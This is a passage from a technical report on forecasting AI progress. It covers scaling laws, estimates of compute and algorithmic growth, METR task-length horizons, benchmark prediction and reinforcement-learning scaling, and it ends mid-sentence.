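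To estimate when transformative AI will arrive, Epoch AI's model projects spending on the largest training runs, the compute that a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress, with a limit on each. Multiplying the three gives the effective compute available each year. With its default inputs, the model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50 percent by 2029 and 90 percent by 2084. Epoch AI warned that the model extrapolates trends and does not represent its authors' overall view.

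### How far the date moves

The Direct Approach depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured well, the slowdown factor s and the required length of convincing text k. The required compute is proportional to (k/s)^(1/γ), so with γ near 0.155, a tenfold increase in k multiplies the compute by about three million. Epoch AI took its distributions for s and k from polls of its own staff. The 80 percent interval for k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

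Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, varied these inputs in 2024. Separately, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of Epoch AI's defaults with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The table compares the resulting medians. The starting years differ because the analyses used different versions of the model, so only changes within each row are comparable.

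| Change to the model | Median year before | Median year after |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2033 | 2076 |
| Ten times as much convincing text required | 2033 | 2057 |
| Inputs from tournament experts | 2036 | 2052 |
| Inputs from superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 2036 | 2065 |
| Refitted Chinchilla law | 2054 | 2044 |
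| Refitted law including the five excluded runs | 2054 | 2040 |

Most of these changes move the date later. When Convergence Analysis changed s or k in the other direction, the median moved much less and never came before 2025, because the model already takes into account that existing runs had not been enough.

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's code instead of its interactive model, and Convergence Analysis cautions against reading them as an updated forecast. The refit lowered the median compute requirement from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2030 from 10 to 19 percent. The final row deserves less weight because its fit barely determines the constant B.

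The refit that made progress toward a fixed total loss look slower in the previous section makes progress look faster in the Direct Approach, because the target there is a small reducible loss. With the refit's higher floor, more of the remaining loss is treated as the natural unpredictability of text, so existing models appear closer to human writing. With its higher γ, the remaining distance also closes faster. In the example above, with k at 5,600 and s at 53, the required compute falls from about 10^31 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

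This makes the floor the weakest point of the calculation. The example needs a reducible loss of 0.017 nats, but the standard error of the refitted floor alone is 0.03, and the floor varies even more between fits. A reader's comment on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* makes the related objection that the fitted floor is the limit for one architecture, trained in one way on one kind of data, and may not equal the entropy of the text. If the true entropy were 0.03 nats below the floor, a judge with s = 53 could identify the model after about 3,100 tokens, or little more than half a scientific paper, however much compute the model had.

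Epoch AI represents uncertainty in α and β by drawing them from normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.05. When the curve is fitted to data, a lower α comes with a lower A. If α falls from 0.34 to 0.29 while A stays fixed, the parameter term for a model with 10 billion parameters rises from 0.16 to 0.51 nats, which Hoffmann and colleagues' runs clearly rule out. Unless the draws for A and α vary together, part of the spread in the forecast comes from curves that don't fit the original measurements.

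The calculation also assumes that enough training text is available. To reach the target in the example, a compute-optimal model would need about 600 trillion tokens under the refit and 22 quadrillion under the original fit, compared with 18 trillion for Marin's largest run. The Chinchilla formula also describes general web text, while the forecast concerns scientific papers, so adding more web pages might lower the average loss without lowering the loss on scientific papers much.

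Barnett and Besiroglu proposed experiments to reduce the uncertainty. To measure the slowdown factor s, volunteers would read text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a human or a model had written it. Comparing their stopping points with those of an ideal judge would give s and show whether it is the same for different models. They also suggested testing the whole method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where the compute that programs needed to match humans is already known.

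## The historical record: compute growth, better algorithms and calendar time

The halving time from the first section, ln 2 / (γ ln(Gh)), depends on the exponent γ, the yearly growth of training compute G, and the yearly gain from better methods h. There are fairly good estimates of G. Estimates of h vary much more, and h may depend on G.

### How fast training compute grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the central rate, compute has grown about 10,000-fold in total, which cuts the reducible loss by about three quarters if γ = 0.154. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 850 times Chinchilla's budget.

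Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate.

Some of this growth comes from longer training runs, whose length has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and everything else stayed the same, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

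Chip supply is another limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The top developers' computing power has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects that within a few years these developers' growth may depend more directly on total chip production. Speeding up production would be hard because companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI.

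The table shows the halving time under each limit. The last column adds a threefold yearly gain from better methods, a common estimate.

| Case | G | Halving time, γ = 0.154 | Halving time, γ = 0.178 | Halving time, γ = 0.154 and h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2020 | 5 | 2.8 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Same trend without longer runs | 3.6 | 3.5 years | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |
| Growth no faster than chip sales | 2.5 | 4.9 years | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
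| Constant spending on ever cheaper chips | 1.49 | 11.3 years | 9.8 years | 3.0 years |

If G fell from 5 to 2.5, each halving would take about two years longer without better methods, but only about half a year longer with them. The half-year estimate depends on h staying at 3 when compute growth slows.

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) works out a stricter case, in which the physical budget stays constant and compute accumulates from year to year. If efficiency doubles every two years, total compute after ten years is 90 times its starting value, which with γ = 0.154 halves the reducible loss. If efficiency never improves, total compute is only 11 times its starting value, and the reducible loss falls by 31 percent.

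### Estimating progress from past models

Researchers don't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually measure it as the improvement that growth in compute can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output left over after accounting for labor and capital.

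The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula that includes the date. In simplified form it is

L = E + A/(N e^(ut))^α + B/(D e^(vt))^β

Here t is the year a model appeared, and u and v are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. It therefore fell 2.8-fold each year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

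One weakness is that the newest methods and the largest budgets tend to go into the same models, so their effects are hard to separate. In a 2025 note on selection bias, Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might make the total about ten times smaller. Even then, the required compute would have halved roughly every year.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that reaching GPT-2's loss took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, an improvement of 2.5-fold a year. They also list estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole development process, including what happens after pretraining. Epoch AI warned in February 2026 that relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The halving time changes less because it depends on the logarithm of h. With G = 5 and γ = 0.154, it is 1.8 years if h is 2.5 and 1.2 years if h is 10.

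### Lower coefficients and higher exponents

A more basic limitation of the 2024 formula is that it multiplies N and D by the same factors at every scale, so it can only describe progress that lowers the coefficients A and B. Progress can also raise the exponents, which has very different consequences.

If the reducible loss on the compute-optimal path is K/C^γ, where C is compute, a method that lowers only K saves the same factor of compute at every scale, as in the earlier example with γ = 1/6. With γ = 0.15, a 10 percent cut in K halves the compute needed to reach a given loss.

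Now suppose that a method raises γ from 0.15 to 0.167, and that the old and new methods do equally well at 10^20 FLOP. To match an old run that used C, the new method needs less compute by a factor of

(C/10^20)^(1 − 0.15/0.167), or about (C/10^20)^0.1

| Compute used by the old method | Saving from a 10% lower coefficient | Saving from the higher exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2.0 times | 0.6 times (a loss) |
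| 10^20 FLOP | 2.0 times | none |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |

A researcher who tested the second method at 10^18 FLOP would probably discard it, although it is the better one for large runs.

A higher exponent also makes a historical trend harder to interpret. If compute grows fivefold a year, the saving in the last column rises by 17 percent a year (5^0.1 ≈ 1.17) even without new discoveries, so the yearly record looks like steady invention. That part of the trend would end if compute stopped growing.

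### From LSTMs to transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold saving to particular innovations. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a set loss. The components included the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the way the model represents word order. Most of the innovations cut compute by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate factors would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlap.

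Because this was so far short of 22,000, they checked whether the savings grow with scale. They trained three kinds of model with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters on the same web text: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four components changed back to early versions, and an LSTM. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from the best loss at each amount of compute and fitted a power law to the result.

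| Model | γ | Halving factor |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 |

All three exponents are well below Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.154, but Porian and colleagues had found similar values, 0.092 to 0.106, with the same tokenizer. The years of changes between the retro and modern transformers barely affected the exponent, whereas the switch from LSTMs to transformers raised it considerably. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 nats.

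Hestness and colleagues had found no such change in slope between word-level models, but they compared LSTMs only with another recurrent design, not with transformers.

Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues' also saves more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this saving rather than measuring it. Assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct, they worked out the loss of a model whose size and data follow the older advice, then found the least compute that would reach the same loss with the optimal split. By their calculation, the saving is almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18-fold at 10^24. It's unclear how many developers ever followed the older advice, so the switch may have contributed less to past progress than these figures suggest.

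The table extends these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the assumed typical budget of a notable model in 2023. The savings multiply together, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms.

| Change | Saving | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

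Scale accounts for 88 percent of the measured log gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could account for the difference. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations might reduce the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

### How far the 88 percent can be trusted

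The largest of these runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so the 2023 figures extrapolate more than 60,000-fold beyond it. At that range, a small error in the LSTM's exponent changes the figures greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent either way, which is like varying the LSTM's exponent from about 0.060 to 0.074.

The total saving depends on what stays fixed as the exponent varies. If the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP stays at its measured value, the saving ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. If the coefficient stays fixed instead, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.2 million-fold. The first test is more informative, because changing the exponent with a fixed coefficient also changes the losses in the measured range. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the saving.

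The statistical error of the LSTM's exponent is only about 0.001, but that doesn't account for the possibility that the LSTMs could have been better. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. The LSTM's training signal also reached back only 32 words or word pieces, while the transformers worked with 128 at a time. Better settings might have given the LSTM a steeper curve. The qualitative finding that the largest gains grew with scale is therefore much more secure than the figure of 352.

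If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline model. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63 percent a year. Compared with ordinary transformers with the same compute budget, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth is zero. Rapid past gains over an old design therefore don't guarantee further gains over current ones.

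### What happens to algorithms if compute slows down

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated algorithmic progress from test results instead of loss. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and described it as

score = k ln C + b

The slope k corresponds to the exponent, and b rises as algorithms improve. Comparisons between models made with the same recipe, across three generations of Meta's Llama, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

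The slope is the least reliable part of the estimate. With the slope from Llama 2, the compute needed falls about fourfold a year, and with the slope from Llama 3.1 it falls about twentyfold. The full range is from 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues also assumed that k never changes. They acknowledge that an innovation could raise k, and the compute needed might then fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this.

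Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show why it matters. With H as the efficiency of the best known algorithms, and with C in suitable units, the usual assumption is

effective compute = H × C

Better algorithms then help without limit, even if compute stays the same. The extreme alternative is

effective compute = min(H, C) × C

In this case, an algorithm is useful only if there is enough compute to take advantage of it. If C is fixed, effective compute cannot exceed C², however good the algorithms become.

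The true relationship is presumably somewhere between the two. As a rough illustration, suppose that the whole threefold yearly gain came from scale-dependent changes and grew as a fixed power of compute. If G fell from 5 to 2.5, h would fall from 3 to about 1.9, and the halving time would be 2.9 years instead of the 2.2 in the earlier table.

However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because budgets kept growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The historical record can't be used to test this, because it contains no long period without compute growth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against extrapolating from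 past algorithmic progress.

### Choosing better data

Some researchers have tried to make error fall faster than a power law by choosing training data more selectively. In Hutter's model, this could help because the learner gains nothing from repeated items. Picking one example of each of the n most common items would make the error fall as n^−z, instead of n^(−z/(1+z)) with random examples. With z = 0.25, halving the error would take 16 times as many selected examples, compared with 32 times as many random ones. If the frequencies of the items fell exponentially, the error with selected examples would too.

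In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues showed in theory that error can fall exponentially with the number of training examples kept, given a good enough ranking of which ones to discard. Image classifiers they trained on pruned datasets did improve faster than a power law. However, most of the ten ranking methods they compared on ImageNet worked poorly, and the best took a lot of computation and needed a label for every image.

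Pruning saves training compute but doesn't remove the need for raw data. In Hutter's model, collecting n different items still requires searching through roughly n^(1+z) random examples. A learning curve that looks exponential in the number of examples kept may therefore still be a power law in the number gathered.

So far there is evidence that better training data greatly reduces the compute language models need, but not that it produces exponential curves. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large comparison of training sets, reported that its own filtered dataset reduced compute tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that most older web datasets in the comparison were within a factor of three of one another. With γ = 0.154, even a tenfold saving lowers the coefficient by 30 percent. A higher exponent would require the saving to keep growing with scale.

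In September 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment by Patel and Han that separated progress in data from progress in models. For models, they compared GPT-2's design and training recipe with those of OLMo 2, a recent open model. For data, they compared OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, with UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. Most of the gain came from the data, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

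Comparisons like this depend on the test, because the loss of a model trained on a dataset is only meaningful relative to a particular text. Filtering that favors educational pages will look best on tests that resemble those pages.

### A change in pace

These rates are averages over past years, and there are signs that the pace has changed. AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so h could rise over time. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this feedback would sustain an acceleration without growth in compute or staff only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from AI after its models had gained 16 points, or 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high,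 but that the gain per point has been rising.

Two months later, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the underlying measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

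*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. In the halving-time formula, the change would be in h, not G. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its rate of increase means squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute. Growth of 15-fold a year (G = 5 and h = 3) would become 225-fold, and the halving time at γ = 0.154 would fall from 1.7 years to 0.8. This is only an illustration, because much recent progress on benchmarks has come from training after pretraining, which the loss curve doesn't describe.

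The estimate of the acceleration is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Including models from other developers lowered it to 1.4, perhaps because the analysis understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace could differ for less well-defined work. Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

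## What a fall in loss buys in measured ability

Most tests of ability count right answers or finished tasks instead of measuring loss, and a power law in loss does not necessarily produce a power law in test scores. To predict scores, researchers usually predict the loss from compute with a scaling law, then convert that loss into an accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

### The S-shaped curve

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual form of the second step, which one can write as

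accuracy = c + a × σ(b(M − L)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here c is the score from guessing, c + a is the ceiling, M is the loss at the middle of the curve, and b is its steepness. All four differ between benchmarks.

The table applies this curve to an imaginary test with no credit for guessing, a ceiling of 100 percent, M = 2.0 nats and b = 20. The losses follow the compute-optimal path in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit.

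| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall in loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.31 | – | 0.2% |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 10^24 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 69% |
| 10^25 | 1.91 | 0.05 | 85% |
| 10^26 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 92% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Accuracy barely moves at first, then rises by about 30 points per step, then rises more slowly again. On a harder test, with a lower M, the same falls in loss might have no visible effect.

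Real tasks often fit this picture badly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 percent) where accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, accuracy got worse, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend. Their test was whether accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so some of the sudden jumps might still fit an S-shaped curve. But such curves are hard to extrapolate before the jump.

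The choice of text for measuring the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering test called CoQA. Which models seemed to answer better at a given loss depended on whether the loss was measured on web text or computer code. On another test, accuracy rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in a second, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

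### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether. With Q as the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, they fit

−ln Q = K/C^g

where K and g differ between benchmarks. This is a power law, but in the negative logarithm of accuracy, so accuracy itself follows an S-shaped curve. If g were 0.2, a model that scored 1 percent would reach about 5, 16, 31 and 48 percent after successive tenfold increases in compute. Near the top of the curve, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate, which then falls as an ordinary power law.

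Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on 12 benchmarks. The main fits used 20 tokens per parameter and budgets up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Predictions for models with up to 6.7 times more compute were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step that grow in the second.

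The direct law in its basic form bounds scores only at 0 and 100 percent, so it implies that unlimited compute would bring perfect scores. It also depends on the training data. Models trained only on C4 scored near chance on code and math, so there was no curve to fit for those tasks.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a neural network instead of a formula to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-shaped curves.

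All these methods work poorly when the small models score close to zero, so Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP solve only 0.5 to 2 percent of GSM8K problems, while the largest, trained with 10^23 FLOP, solves 25.9 percent. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard curve fitted to models of up to 10^22 FLOP underestimated the largest model's accuracy by 12 points, even though Marin had forecast that model's loss almost exactly.

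Their solution is to make the test easier by degrees. They give the model part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or blend its scores for each next token with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. With enough help, even weak models get some answers right. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, H, and more help has much the same effect as more compute. One curve can therefore describe both:

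accuracy ≈ σ(u log C + vH + w)

with an adjustable floor and ceiling. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the largest model's accuracy to within 3 points using the blending method and only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. With the two simpler kinds of hint, the median error across several model families and tests was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for standard curves. The blending method's average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when they used only one training run for each Delphi budget instead of several. Delphi is also the only one of their five model families built as a scaling series with a single data recipe.

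### How small gains add up over many steps

Single questions can hide the value of small improvements. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, generalize the 20-step example from the first section. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p finishes n steps with probability p^n. The longest task it can finish with success rate s therefore has

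H_s = ln s / ln p

steps. For s = 0.5 and p close to 1, this is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

The last row is only 0.09 points better per step than the one above it, so a test of single steps would show almost no progress, but the tasks are ten times longer.

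Suppose the error per step fell with compute at the same rate as the reducible loss, with an exponent of 0.154. Doubling the length of tasks a model can complete would then take as long as halving the reducible loss, or about 1.7 years at recent rates of growth in compute and efficiency. For task lengths to double every few months, the error per step must fall much faster than the average loss on text.

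Sinha and colleagues tested how models perform over many steps by having them keep a running total. The prompt listed five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to the total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones, although their first-turn scores were nearly the same.

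Accuracy fell partly because earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more mistakes at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long, error-free histories almost perfectly but still became less accurate when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem.

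In another test, the models received all the words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent success, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the formula held, GPT-5 would make an error about once in 9,800 steps and Gemini about once in 540. Their accuracies per step would be 99.99 and 99.81 percent, which would look the same on most tests. Large models that answered without written reasoning managed no more than about six numbers.

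The formula p^n assumes that errors are independent. Long tasks are harder than it implies if errors cause further errors, and easier if the model notices and corrects its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues used the formula as an illustration and did not count corrections in their scores. Real tasks of similar length also differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore comes from tasks it cannot do rather than from a chance error in one of many steps.

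If the risk of failure is the same for each minute of a task, a model that completes 70-minute tasks half the time would complete one-minute tasks 99 percent of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this constant-risk model, but in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) he accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of the task length at which models succeed 99 percent of the time differ from METR's by a factor of 20, and which is right can't be determined from the data.

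### The length of tasks that AI can finish

METR measures task length in human time instead of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks at which an AI succeeds in half of its attempts. METR tests each model on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

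In METR's original data, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold a year. Newer models quickly overtook that trend, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, though the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

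METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The horizon, meaning the length of task that models can finish, now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

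The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such errors are hard to rule out for long tasks. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and most human times in the November version are also estimates.

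The same proportional increase in human time can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so whether progress looks exponential or slow depends partly on the measure.

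The choice of tasks also limits what the trend shows. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The November update added tasks that depend more on judgment, such as designing new evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal adds that the best attempt, by Claude Opus 5.5, was borderline, whereas a year earlier every model had clearly fallen short.

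One can also estimate how the horizon depends on compute alone. The capability score of Ho and colleagues also predicts the time horizon fairly well, with the horizon growing as e^(3.69 × score). Combined with their average Llama slope of 0.168, this implies

time horizon ∝ C^(3.69 × 0.168) = C^0.62

so doubling the horizon with the same methods would take about three times the compute. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 slopes would change this to about 2.4 and 7 times. Both are far below the 90-fold increase needed to halve the reducible loss, although the relation between score and horizon comes from models with many different training methods and may not hold for a single recipe.

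### Gains that pretraining loss can't explain

Some scores have risen even faster than time horizons. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a reasoning test in which humans could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 100 percent.

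If compute grows fivefold a year, eight months of growth would cut the reducible loss by about 15 percent. That alone could raise the score from 1 to 70 percent only if accuracy rose extremely steeply as loss fell. The 30-point gap between the two setups can't come from pretraining loss, because both used the same model.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, separated the effect of pretraining compute from that of later improvements on a much larger scale. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions, most of which had been trained further after pretraining. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that only 2 percent of models exceeded at a given level of pretraining compute. They checked whether newer models stayed within the curves fitted to older ones.

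On four of the six tests, which covered knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the limits hardly moved. On difficult math problems, newer models kept exceeding them with the same pretraining compute. Models that had only been pretrained were already near the limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on math and on following instructions, so later training seems to improve scores most on those two tests. Some of the rise in math scores could still come from better pretraining data, which the compute figures don't reflect.

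### Learning curves after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and math, where a program can check the answers, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate R as this training continues:

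R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^s)

In this formula, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning only, R₀ is the starting success rate, R_max is the ceiling, M is the compute at which half the possible gain has occurred, and s is the steepness. When C is well below M, the gain grows as C^s. When C is well above M, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^−s, which is again a power law, but with an exponent unrelated to γ. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and the curve predicted the results of a single run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes in method raised the ceiling, while others mostly affected how quickly the model approached it.

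A performance ceiling for one training recipe doesn't limit the next, but the recent pace of progress partly reflects how little compute reinforcement learning used at first. In February 2026, Ord estimated that this compute could grow about another tenfold before it matched the amount spent on pretraining. After that, further increases would add substantially to the total compute budget. He considers the returns from reinforcement learning much worse than those from pretraining.

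Developers can also spend more compute when the model answers. The simplest way is to let it try k times and count a success if any attempt is right, a measure known as pass@k. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to cover this. For a given model,

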